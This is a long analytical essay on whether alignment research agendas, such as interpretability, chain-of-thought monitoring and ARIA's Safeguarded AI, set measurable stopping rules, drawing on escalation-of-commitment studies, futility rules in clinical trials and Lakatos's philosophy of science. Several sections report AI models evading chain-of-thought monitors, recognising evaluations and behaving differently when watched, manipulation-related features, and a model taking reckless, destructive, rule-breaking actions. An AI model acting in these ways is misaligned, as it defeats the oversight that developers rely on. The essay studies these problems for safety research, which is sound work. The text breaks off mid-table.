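| | Assumption | Measure | Threshold | Who reads it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scenarios | Alignment is hard but solvable | None | None | Anthropic | A different role for the company in each scenario |
| Interpretability target | Tools for reading models will mature before AI becomes very powerful | Share of problems detected, not defined | "Most" | Anthropic | Not stated |
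| Tracking written reasoning | A model's reasoning reveals its intentions | Left to developers | None | Developers, and the public through their reports | Developers weigh the result in training and release decisions |
| ARIA's phases | A specialised team must build the AI its plan needs | None | None | ARIA's staff | One grant of £18m, or none |

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from uncertainty about how difficult it will be to make advanced AI safe. The company described three scenarios and its role in each:

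- **Optimistic.** Existing methods, such as training on human feedback, are already largely sufficient. Anthropic might move its efforts to helping policymakers with wider risks, such as shifts in international power.
- **Intermediate.** Catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would identify the risks and spread safe ways to train powerful systems.
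- **Pessimistic.** Nobody can control a system that is broadly more intelligent than people. Anthropic would collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the situation were only close to this, it might work on safety while trying to halt AI progress in the meantime.

Few groups have said so openly what they would do if their own field turned out to be hopeless. But the scenarios are hard to tell apart. Anthropic wrote that the failure of safety techniques would be a key indicator that the problem is insoluble, but a technique can fail for many other reasons, as Redwood's classifier showed. Success is ambiguous too. Anthropic expected that if its methods worked, its models would appear aligned even on very hard tests. It said this could mean either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic,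 since a deceptive model would also pass those tests.

Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, and that it would have a 95% chance of passing the tests if safe and a 90% chance if deceptive. A pass raises the observer's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to only about 51% (0.475 / 0.925). Anthropic thought interpretability might be able to tell a safe model from a deceptive one, and that other approaches almost certainly could not.

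Until then, it said, it should act as if the scenario might be pessimistic unless it had "sufficient evidence" to the contrary, but it did not say what would be sufficient. It is also not obvious what acting this way requires of a company that builds frontier models, since rapid scaling is fairly safe in the optimistic scenario but reckless in the pessimistic one.

Anthropic's later statements mostly concern the risk from its current models. In February 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, put the risk of catastrophic sabotage by these models at very low but not negligible. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to alignment failures from "very low" to "low" in the system card (the report published with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It had become less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour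 in cybersecurity evaluations.

This change shows the company revises its estimates in public. But a low risk today is compatible with all three scenarios, because the pessimistic one may look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. An Anthropic researcher makes a similar distinction in the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calling most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remaining very worried about future ones.

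Anthropic has also said that by 15 January 2027 it will publish either a proposal for how governments could target the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Such a proposal would resemble its planned response to a nearly pessimistic scenario. However, Anthropic's stated reason is that automated AI research could outpace governance and safety measures, not that it has found alignment unsolvable.

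### The 2027 interpretability target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made a more ambitious prediction, saying he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems.

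Both depend on the assumption that interpretability can mature in time to matter. Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI, and thought AI might match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027. The target date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

"Most" sets a rough threshold, but checking whether a method meets it requires knowing the total number of problems. Nobody can count the undiscovered problems in an ordinary model, so researchers can calculate a detection rate only for problems they have planted or confirmed in some other way. Amodei did not say which problems count, how often a method must succeed to be reliable, or what Anthropic would do if it missed the target.

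Anthropic has made more use of interpretability since then. In September 2025 it examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, which it believed nobody had done before with a frontier language model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's researchers used SAEs to find features in Claude Mythos Preview, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and estimated which features influenced the model's behaviour. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It also reported that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware of breaking the rules at the time, which a test of behaviour alone could not show.

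These findings are useful, but they don't show how many problems the methods missed. The *AuditBench* comparison used planted behaviours, which is closer to what the target requires, but even with the best tool its AI investigator failed in about two in five attempts.

Anthropic had planned more work of this kind. The May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* included an alignment goal due on 1 October. The company would systematically check its training data against the published principles for Claude's behaviour, include interpretability findings in its alignment assessments, and validate its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

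On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability evidence appeared in all its recent system cards. It had also used misaligned models to test its arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended". Of the two, only the tests could have produced a detection rate. The company retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals are most effective. It had already stopped routinely using the new check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later repeat found nothing either. Those are sensible reasons to drop a check, but Anthropic hadn't published them beforehand.

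Another goal on the same roadmap was much easier to judge because it included a comparison. Anthropic wanted a method of attacking its own safeguards that outperformed the people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways past them. It compared an automated system with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, so Anthropic declared the goal complete ahead of its January 2027 deadline.

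The roadmap doesn't list the 2027 interpretability target. On the stricter reading, which sets the deadline at the start of 2027, less than a month remained in early December 2026. None of the evidence so far shows reliable detection of most problems.

### Written reasoning that others can read

A second AI system can read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect this to work. The first is that a long enough sequence of reasoning steps must pass through the text the model writes. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token and can return to the earlier layers only through that text. The second reason is that models tend to think out loud even when they do not have to, although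 this habit is easier to lose.

Necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. The model might write it in a form nobody understands, or write the harmless parts and leave the rest in its activations. Korbak and colleagues listed several developments that could make the text less informative:

- more training that rewards only correct final answers, which may let the reasoning drift away from readable language
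- training that directly rewards reasoning for looking good
- indirect pressure of the same kind, for example when developers train a model's answers to please people and the reasoning changes with them
- new architectures that reason in internal numbers instead of words

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (2025) recommends that developers create measures of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. But if a method greatly improved alignment and only slightly reduced monitorability, the developer might reasonably accept the loss.

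This request specifies the assumption, the kind of measurement and the readers, but not a threshold. Korbak and colleagues said it was unclear how much monitorability would be enough in a given domain. They also worried that a firm commitment to preserving it could rule out better ways of making models safe.

Researchers soon proposed measures. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model score reasoning for legibility and coverage, which takes few enough resources to do routinely. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) links its assumptions to prediction markets, where participants bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. Outsiders can use these markets to report that an assumption is failing, but the paper's conclusion doesn't set a price at which its research plan would change.

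OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing results. It announced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025). The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three types of evaluation and a common metric. OpenAI later added results to the system cards of models going back to o3, so readers can follow the trend, and released data and code for other developers to use. Anthropic's system cards include related measurements, such as how often a monitor that can read the model's reasoning detects that the model is carrying out a hidden task.

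The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 could hardly ever shape its chain of thought on request, which OpenAI considered a good sign. But in September 2026, the system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI said models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, although the evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI concluded that it also needed ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

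This is the best example so far of a published measurement detecting the failure that researchers had warned about. OpenAI reported an unwelcome result about its own product, and earlier scores were available for comparison. OpenAI also began to release the model to selected customers. The July 2025 recommendations ask developers only to consider monitorability, so it is impossible to say whether the release was consistent with them. If OpenAI had announced beforehand the minimum score it required to count monitoring as a main safeguard, outsiders could have checked whether it kept to this.

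Developers may be able to recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to be monitorable helped in a range of settings, including on models whose monitorability had declined. The paper treats missing information as the most urgent problem, since a monitor can't learn anything from reasoning that adds nothing to the prompt. But Korbak and colleagues had warned that directly shaping the reasoning could make it less faithful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also leaves open whether the gains would last if the model were trained further or tried to evade the monitor.

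### When models recognise a test

Most alignment tests rely on the assumption that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well in similar real situations. This assumption is much weaker if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in September 2025, reported that the model said it seemed to be in a test, or refused on similar grounds, in about 13% of conversations run by an automated auditor. In scenarios devised by the UK AI Security Institute, the model mentioned an evaluation without prompting 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the model directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. It may therefore have become more inclined to think about tests without becoming better at recognising them.

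Anthropic then tested whether this awareness explained the model's good behaviour. It used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during maintenance, when the system would not log the deletion. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in more than 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none.

Next, the researchers suppressed directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, one calling a scenario fictional and the other calling it real. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. With some of them, it also began to misbehave. The misbehaviour rate was 0–5% of scenarios for most directions and 8–9% at most. Suppressing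 ten random SAE directions produced no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

The 8–9% is the worst result from 14 attempts, with the strength of the intervention adjusted by hand, so it is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in use. It was still below the roughly 11% that Claude Sonnet 4 scored with no intervention. Suppression produced only one or a few failures in a second set of 50 scenarios, about sabotaging research, and none in a third, about financial crime. In the related tests with the automated auditor, the model mostly followed harmful instructions instead of pursuing its own goals. Anthropic could not completely rule out that some of the directions also represented ethical considerations.

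Even so, the experiment gave a reason to doubt perfect scores. Zero failures in 100 independent trials would normally suggest a true failure rate below about 3%. That calculation accounts for chance but not for a model that behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested.

Researchers had warned of this danger well before it appeared. In 2023, Anthropic wrote about models that might be "playing along" with tests designed to tempt them, and said it was studying how a model's awareness of its situation affects its behaviour. Two months before Sonnet 4.5's release, Korbak and colleagues noted that models sometimes know they are being evaluated and may act differently as a result. But neither document gave developers a usable signpost, meaning a level of awareness at which they should stop trusting a test.

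Anthropic had to interpret the finding after seeing the results. It called the model's remarks about being tested an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic, but still thought the model was generally very safe. Many less obvious tests had drawn no such remarks, and the model's behaviour in early internal and external use broadly matched its behaviour in the tests. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, was more cautious about its own results. It could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low deception rates it measured.

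Anthropic did change its methods. For Sonnet 4.5, it already used a filter to reject some implausible scenarios, and the model's awareness scores were about 25% higher without it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the company stopped publishing full results for a set of scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations of crime. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes its explanation that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of this kind. Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that, for Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in the model's activations and studied what happened when it suppressed that awareness.

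Models can still recognise evaluations, even with more realistic tests and better measurements. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluations significantly more often than earlier models. It also found significant evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, some of which the model did not express. Discarding every scenario a model recognises also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

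### ARIA's stage gates

A stage gate is a point between phases of a project at which a funder decides whether to continue. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme had gates in two of its three parts. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" with verifiable safeguards. The first part would build the mathematical tools, the second the specialised AI to use them, and the third the applications.

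For the second part, ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered up to five teams enough money for one or two people to spend three and a half months developing a full proposal. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) then invited these teams and anyone else to compete for a single grant of £18 million, with a deadline of 1 October.

ARIA cancelled the competition instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now thought general models would soon be able to do much of what the new team was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues he would probably not select any team. One of them,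 the chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

The gate saved ARIA from committing £18 million to work it no longer thought necessary, although the applicants had already spent time on their proposals. But ARIA had designed the gate to choose between teams, and it made its decision for reasons unrelated to their quality. Like Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploratory projects, the gate set roughly when to decide but not what evidence the decision should depend on. In April 2025, ARIA could have written down how capable it expected models to be by October on METR's measure, and at what level it would cancel.

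The third part also had two phases, the first for learning what customers needed and the second for building AI applications for physical systems such as energy networks. In 2026, ARIA announced on the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, that it would not go ahead with the second phase. The first-phase projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extending a few. ARIA said faster AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not openly release high-risk AI with both beneficial and harmful uses.

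ARIA's announcement was unusually direct about which assumption had failed. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to provide powerful AI than a general chat service, but a safer method reduces risk less if people can openly obtain dangerous systems. The announcement did not identify the release or capability that had falsified the assumption, or refer to any test that ARIA had set for it.

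Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools and made cybersecurity the first area of application. Ammann also said the change was made partly because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA had said in November that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, but by May it had replaced the original route to reducing AI risk with the aim of making society more resilient.

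Both cancellations belong under *judged afterwards*. Ammann's plan lists assumptions that ARIA will keep reviewing before the programme ends in late 2027, including ones about how well alignment methods will keep working as AI advances and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. She gave no measure for either.

### Evidence from deployment and from the laboratory

ARIA changed course because of events outside its projects. Its teams could have met every technical goal without discovering that general-purpose models were about to make the specialised AI unnecessary, or that dangerous AI would be openly available. An agenda often rests on assumptions about what developers will build and release, and researchers can test these only by watching what developers do.

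Real use also includes requests and accidents that test designers did not think of, and a model is less likely to classify it as a test. During the development of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's staff used early versions for ordinary programming. An older model checked about 10% of the actions, and the company found no increase in worrying behaviour. This is good evidence about everyday programming, but it provides little information about rare opportunities for misconduct, such as a chance to destroy evidence unnoticed, or about misconduct that the older model could not detect.

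In a laboratory, researchers can create those rare situations as often as they like, and before a model is powerful enough to do serious harm. They can also change one thing at a time. Watching customers use Sonnet 4.5 would never have shown them how it behaves in the same scenario with its awareness suppressed. With a deployed model, researchers learn only about the problems somebody notices, but they know which behaviours they have planted in a test model, so they can count how many a method misses.

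The two kinds of evidence are most informative when a developer predicts one from the other. Anthropic mentioned "very surprising discontinuities between testing and deployment" as a possible warning sign, and said it had seen none in its small trials. A numerical threshold would make this a proper signpost. Suppose a developer predicts from its tests that one in 10,000 actions will be a serious violation. If a monitor then checks 20,000 actions in a trial, the developer should expect about two violations. If the prediction were right, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one in 900 such trials. The developer could therefore announce beforehand that eight or more violations would halt the release and lead it to re-examine whether its tests work.

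## What other fields show about fixing stopping rules in advance

A developer who announces that eight violations will halt a release still has to halt it after the eighth. Hardly any alignment research group has made such a promise, so the field has little evidence on whether people keep them. Managers, psychologists and medical researchers have more experience with these promises, but they often have advantages that a small research group lacks, because they can observe the same kind of decision hundreds of times and usually agree on what counts as success.

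### More money for a failing choice

The classic experiment on failing projects comes from the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), he gave business students the accounts of an imaginary company in decline and took them through three steps:

1. The student awarded $10 million for research and development to one of the company's two divisions.
2. The student read the results for the next five years. Some learned that their division had recovered while the other sank, and some learned the opposite.
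3. The student divided another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion.

Some students chose which division to fund, while others read that somebody else had made the choice. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports how the 119 students who had chosen for themselves then allocated new money. They gave their division 64.8% of it, or about $13 million, if the division had done badly, and 46.0%, or $9.2 million, if it had done well. Psychologists call this tendency escalation of commitment. It was weaker among students who had inherited the choice, which suggests that people were partly trying to justify their own decision.

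The students had too little information to work out which division would give the better return, so they could defend either choice. It is not obviously a mistake to think a struggling division needs money more than a healthy one. The experiment therefore shows that bad news changed the students' choices, but not that it made them choose wrongly.

The result has also been hard to reproduce. Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's original materials and changed the subject from research to advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, people reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad news and about 55.2% after good news. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used Staw's scenario in Polish. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it.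 The study did not ask them to justify their first choice in writing, as Staw had, and that step may have made his students more committed.

Other studies have been more favorable to Staw's result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose authors registered their plans beforehand, partly supports it. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) used methods from experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment.

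The evidence is firmer for a related effect, the influence of money that people have already spent and cannot recover. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined about 100 results published since 1976. In decisions about whether to continue a project, higher past spending increased people's willingness to continue by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, so the typical person who had spent a lot was keener to go on than about two-thirds of those who had spent little or nothing. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and journals may have rejected some studies that found no effect. Roth and colleagues calculated that about 75 such studies would have to be missing to bring the average down to 0.2.

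They also found that familiarity with economic reasoning did not reliably protect people, and that the effect on projects was larger when more time separated the first investment from the later decision. An agenda that has run for five years may therefore be harder to drop than one that has run for five months. However, the participants mostly read short scenarios and had no private knowledge of whether their project was promising, whereas a researcher who continues after a bad result may know something that outsiders do not. Research groups can also scale back long-running work, as the Google DeepMind team did with sparse autoencoders after years of effort.

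### What happens when managers set a limit

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five ways to reduce senior executives' strong bias towards continuing with failing new products. Asking the executives to commit to their own stopping rule at launch did not help much, and neither did giving them better information. Giving them a predetermined rule helped more, as did bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop. The new person did marginally better than the predetermined rule, but no remedy removed the bias completely.

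This result is awkward for a research group, which would normally write its own rule. Like an executive, a researcher who hopes to continue might choose a lenient limit or later decide that circumstances have changed. A rule set by a funder or another laboratory would avoid part of the problem.

Bringing in a new decision-maker is harder in alignment than in a company, where another manager can read the sales figures. Few people can judge whether an agent foundations programme has stalled, and many of those who can are friends or rivals of the people running it. The evidence from outside the laboratory is also more qualified. In *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) studied a working organisation and found only conditional support for having different people make the first decision and later ones.

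A milder remedy is to hold people accountable for how they reach a decision. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies and found that this one reduced escalation, while holding people accountable for the outcome tended to increase it. Psychologists later repeated the test twice and found no effect either time, even though the second test had more participants and put stronger pressure on them to account for the decision. A group's promise to explain how it makes decisions is therefore unlikely to help much.

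A threshold can even encourage people to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business students a case about a company that had launched a new valve for car engines. Some read that the valve needed a market share of at least 25%. Everyone then learned that its share had been 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two. Of the students given the threshold, 72.6% chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of the others.

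The effect was strongest among students who had taken over the product, 68.8% of whom continued with the threshold, compared with 35.5% without it. Bringing in a new decision-maker therefore helped much less when the product had only just missed a threshold. In a second experiment, students read that the company should end the project if its share fell below 10%. It fell to 9.5%, and 60% continued anyway, compared with 42.9% of students without a rule, although this difference could be due to chance.

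Liang attributes this to people treating the threshold as a goal in itself and feeling that a near miss is nearly a success. The experiments did not include a product that missed by a wide margin. The students were also free to ignore the rule, so the experiments are better evidence about optional thresholds than about enforced ones.

Near misses are likely in alignment research because scores are noisy and researchers can always improve a method a little. Google DeepMind's sparse probes might have narrowly missed a numerical threshold if the team had set one. To keep a near miss from prolonging an agenda, a group could make stopping the default by having the agenda's computing budget expire on a fixed date unless the method has passed its test. Someone outside the team would then have to approve new funding for the work to continue after a near miss.

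### Accepting a paper before the results

Psychologists have also tried to reduce the reward for a favourable result. Journals normally decide whether to publish a paper after seeing its results, which gives researchers a reason to bury failures or to keep analysing the data until they get a favourable result. With a registered report, the journal decides before anyone knows the results, based on reviews of the question and the methods.

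Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The comparison was observational, because researchers chose which format to use. Those with risky hypotheses have more reason to want guaranteed publication, and many registered reports repeat earlier studies whose results people already doubt. These differences could explain part of the gap. But it is hard to believe that psychologists are right about their first hypothesis 96% of the time, and Scheel and colleagues thought that less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explained part of the gap too.

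Filing a plan may have less effect when no journal has agreed to publish the study regardless of its results. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64% of preregistered psychology papers and 79% of others. Their preregistered group included both registered reports and studies with only a filed plan, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of filing a plan from the effect of a journal's commitment.

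Registered reports fix a test in advance and guarantee publication whatever the result. The evidence suggests that researchers publish many more failures under this arrangement. But registered reports don't set a rule for when to give up a hypothesis, so a researcher can publish a failure and start another study of the same idea the next day.

This lesson carries over fairly well to small groups, because the arrangement can work for a single test. It requires agreement on what would count as a pass, which is often the hard part in alignment. Journals matter less in a field where groups publish many results on their own websites, but groups still depend on funders. A funder could approve a test and promise the team another year of salaries whatever the result, provided the team publishes it. Researchers would then have less to lose from reporting that their method failed, and could spend the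 year on something else.

### Stopping a clinical trial for futility

Medical researchers often specify beforehand when they will stop a trial for futility, meaning that it is unlikely to succeed. An independent committee examines the results partway through and estimates the trial's conditional power, the probability that it will end with a statistically significant benefit given the data so far. If this falls below a threshold set in the trial's plan, the committee can recommend stopping.

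The estimate also depends on what the researchers assume about the remaining patients. Suppose a trial measures the benefit of a drug as a z-score, the difference between the treated and untreated groups divided by its standard error, and needs at least 1.96 at the end. Halfway through, the score is 0.5. There are two natural ways to continue the calculation:

- If the second half follows the trend of the first, the expected final score is about 0.71. The probability of reaching 1.96 is about 4%.
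- If the remaining patients benefit as much as the researchers originally hoped, in a trial designed to have a 90% chance of success, the probability is about 51%.

With a boundary of 20%, the trial would stop under the first assumption and continue under the second. A plan that gives only the boundary therefore doesn't determine whether the trial stops.

Biogen's trials of aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, show how much such an assumption can matter. The company ran two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and set the boundary for conditional power at 20%. In March 2019 it stopped both after an interim analysis put them below the boundary. The analysis pooled data from both trials to predict how each would end, assuming the drug would work about equally well in both.

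More patients had completed their treatment while the analysis was under way, and in October 2019 Biogen announced results from the larger dataset. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on a placebo, a statistically significant difference. ENGAGE showed no benefit. Against the advice of its outside experts, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would discontinue the drug.

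The trials ended early because a precise rule relied on a mistaken assumption, and this left evidence that experts could not agree on how to interpret. But the assumption was part of a written plan, so they could identify it and argue about it. Nobody can do that when a group stops because of a general impression that progress is too slow.

The futility calculation itself does not carry over to alignment research. EMERGE and ENGAGE had more than 3,000 patients between them and one main outcome, a standard score for the severity of dementia. An agenda may have three or four informative tests in its lifetime, each measuring something different, so a group has to estimate its chances by judgement. It can still copy the independent committee and the practice of writing down what it expects from the remaining work. MIRI's stated reason for leaving agent foundations is also close to futility, since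 a trial can be unlikely to reach its goal in the time available even if the drug works.

### Two failed tests

A group with only a few tests can still write a stopping rule in terms of probability. Suppose a team thinks there is a 40% chance that a method will transform the field. It plans two tests, and thinks each has a 30% chance of failing if the method will transform the field and an 85% chance if it won't. The team commits to stopping if its confidence in the method drops below 10%.

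After one failure, the team's confidence should be:

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.63 ≈ 19%

If the second test also fails, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the result is:

(0.12 × 0.3) / (0.12 × 0.3 + 0.51 × 0.85) = 0.036 / 0.4695 ≈ 8%

The team's confidence is 19% after the first failure, which is still above its limit, and falls below the limit after the second, so the team stops. If the second test had succeeded, confidence would have risen to about 52%.

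The answer depends heavily on numbers that a disappointed team might want to revise. The table shows what happens if one of them changes.

| | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| The original estimates | 19% | 8% |
| The team starts at 60% instead of 40% | 35% | 16% |
| Each test fails half the time even if the claim is true | 28% | 19% |
| The two tests share a flaw | 19% | 15% |

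The team stops only if it uses its original estimates. The revision in the third row is the most tempting, because a team that has just failed twice can easily persuade itself that the tests were harsher than it had thought. Redwood gave similar explanations for its classifier's failures, though they may have been right.

In the last row, the second test is likely to fail again for the same reason as the first. The 15% comes from assuming that, after one failure, the second test fails with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. If both tests used the same faulty dataset and the second was certain to repeat the first result, the second test would add no evidence and confidence would stay at 19%. The negative results on sparse autoencoders had a milder version of this problem, since they all came from Gemma models.

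To write a rule like this, the team has to settle several things before it sees any results:

1. What "transform the field" means, and by what date. Without a definition, nobody can say how likely a test is to fail if the claim is true.
2. How confident it is now.
3. How often each test would fail if the method were good, and how often if it were not.
4. Which flaws the tests might share.
5. The level at which it will stop, and who will then move to other work.

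The 10% limit also needs a reason. For example, the team might think that success would be worth about ten times the remaining effort. Below a 10% chance of success, the expected benefit would then be less than the effort required.

Even with accurate estimates, the rule has a 9% chance of dropping a method that would transform the field (both tests fail, 0.3²) and about a 28% chance of continuing with one that would not (at least one test succeeds, 1 − 0.85²). A drug company can check over many trials how often its rules make such mistakes, but a small research group may make this decision only two or three times, too few to show whether its estimates were good. Writing the estimates down still helps in a more modest way, because colleagues can question them before the team has a result to defend, and everyone can see afterwards if the team changes them.

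### Lakatos and programmes in decline

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that no rule of this kind could settle whether scientists should give up a line of research. In essays from the early 1970s he described science as a competition between research programmes, each with a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they change a less central assumption instead. Lakatos called a programme progressive if these changes led to new predictions, some of which turned out to be right, and degenerating if they only explained away failures.

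One of his examples was William Prout's proposal in 1815 that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Careful measurements put chlorine at about 35.5, which seemed to refute it. A century later, scientists learned that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights of about 35 and 37. A chemist with a rule to drop ideas that failed tests would have given up Prout's decades before anyone could explain the chlorine measurement.

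Lakatos concluded that a degenerating programme can recover, so people only know in hindsight that its decline was final. He thought scientists could rationally keep working on it in the meantime, as long as they admitted how badly it was doing and did not hide the risk. He also thought journals could reasonably reject its papers and funders could refuse to pay for it.

Neural networks are the obvious example from AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that its most basic form could not compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many researchers turned to programs that followed explicit rules. Interest revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an effective way to train networks with several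 layers. By about 2000 other methods were again more fashionable. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, and today's leading AI models are all neural networks.

Almost any reasonable stopping rule set in 1969 would have ended neural network research too early. Minsky and Papert's proof was correct, but it applied only to a particular kind of network. ARC's worst-case rule has the same limitation, since a counterexample to one algorithm does not rule out similar ones.

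But the example is weaker evidence against stopping rules than it seems. Neural networks needed much faster computers and far more data before they could beat the alternatives, and researchers in 1969 could not have produced either by continuing their work. A group that stopped then could have named those conditions and returned when somebody met them. A laboratory choosing what to do next also needs to know what share of abandoned methods later succeed, which one recovery cannot show.

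### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, argued that this account gave scientists no guidance. If a programme may always recover, judging it to be degenerating never obliges anybody to leave it. The standard has practical force only with a time limit, and any limit seems arbitrary. Feyerabend asked why scientists who had reasonably waited ten years should not wait a little longer, since the programme might recover in the eleventh.

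Several alignment groups are on the first side of this dilemma. ARC's warning about continued failure has no date, and Gao's metrics for ambitious interpretability do not show when to give up.

Feyerabend's second point, that time limits are arbitrary, is weaker in alignment research than in pure science. A chemist in 1850 lost little if Prout's idea took another 60 years. Many alignment researchers expect dangerous AI within ten or twenty years, and for them a method that arrives later would be nearly useless for its original purpose. They can set a time limit by working backwards from that date. If a group expects to need a technique in eight years, and companies would need three years of engineering before they could use it, the group has about five years for the basic research. That limit is based on a forecast rather than chosen arbitrarily, though it is only as good as the forecast.

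Lakatos and Feyerabend argued mostly about what it is rational to believe in or work on. A laboratory also has to decide how to spend a limited budget, so it can stop funding a programme that it still thinks might be right.

### Who should carry on

In a 1990 paper on the division of labour in science, the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that the best choice for each scientist can add up to a bad result for the whole community. If all of them work on the approach that looks most promising, nobody finds out whether a less promising one would have worked.

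An invented example shows the size of the effect. Ten groups are trying to solve a problem, and exactly one of two approaches can succeed. Based on the evidence, approach A has a 70% chance of being the right one and approach B has a 30% chance. Each group working on the right approach has an independent 30% chance of solving the problem.

| Groups on A | Groups on B | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
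|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 68% |
| 8 | 2 | 81% |
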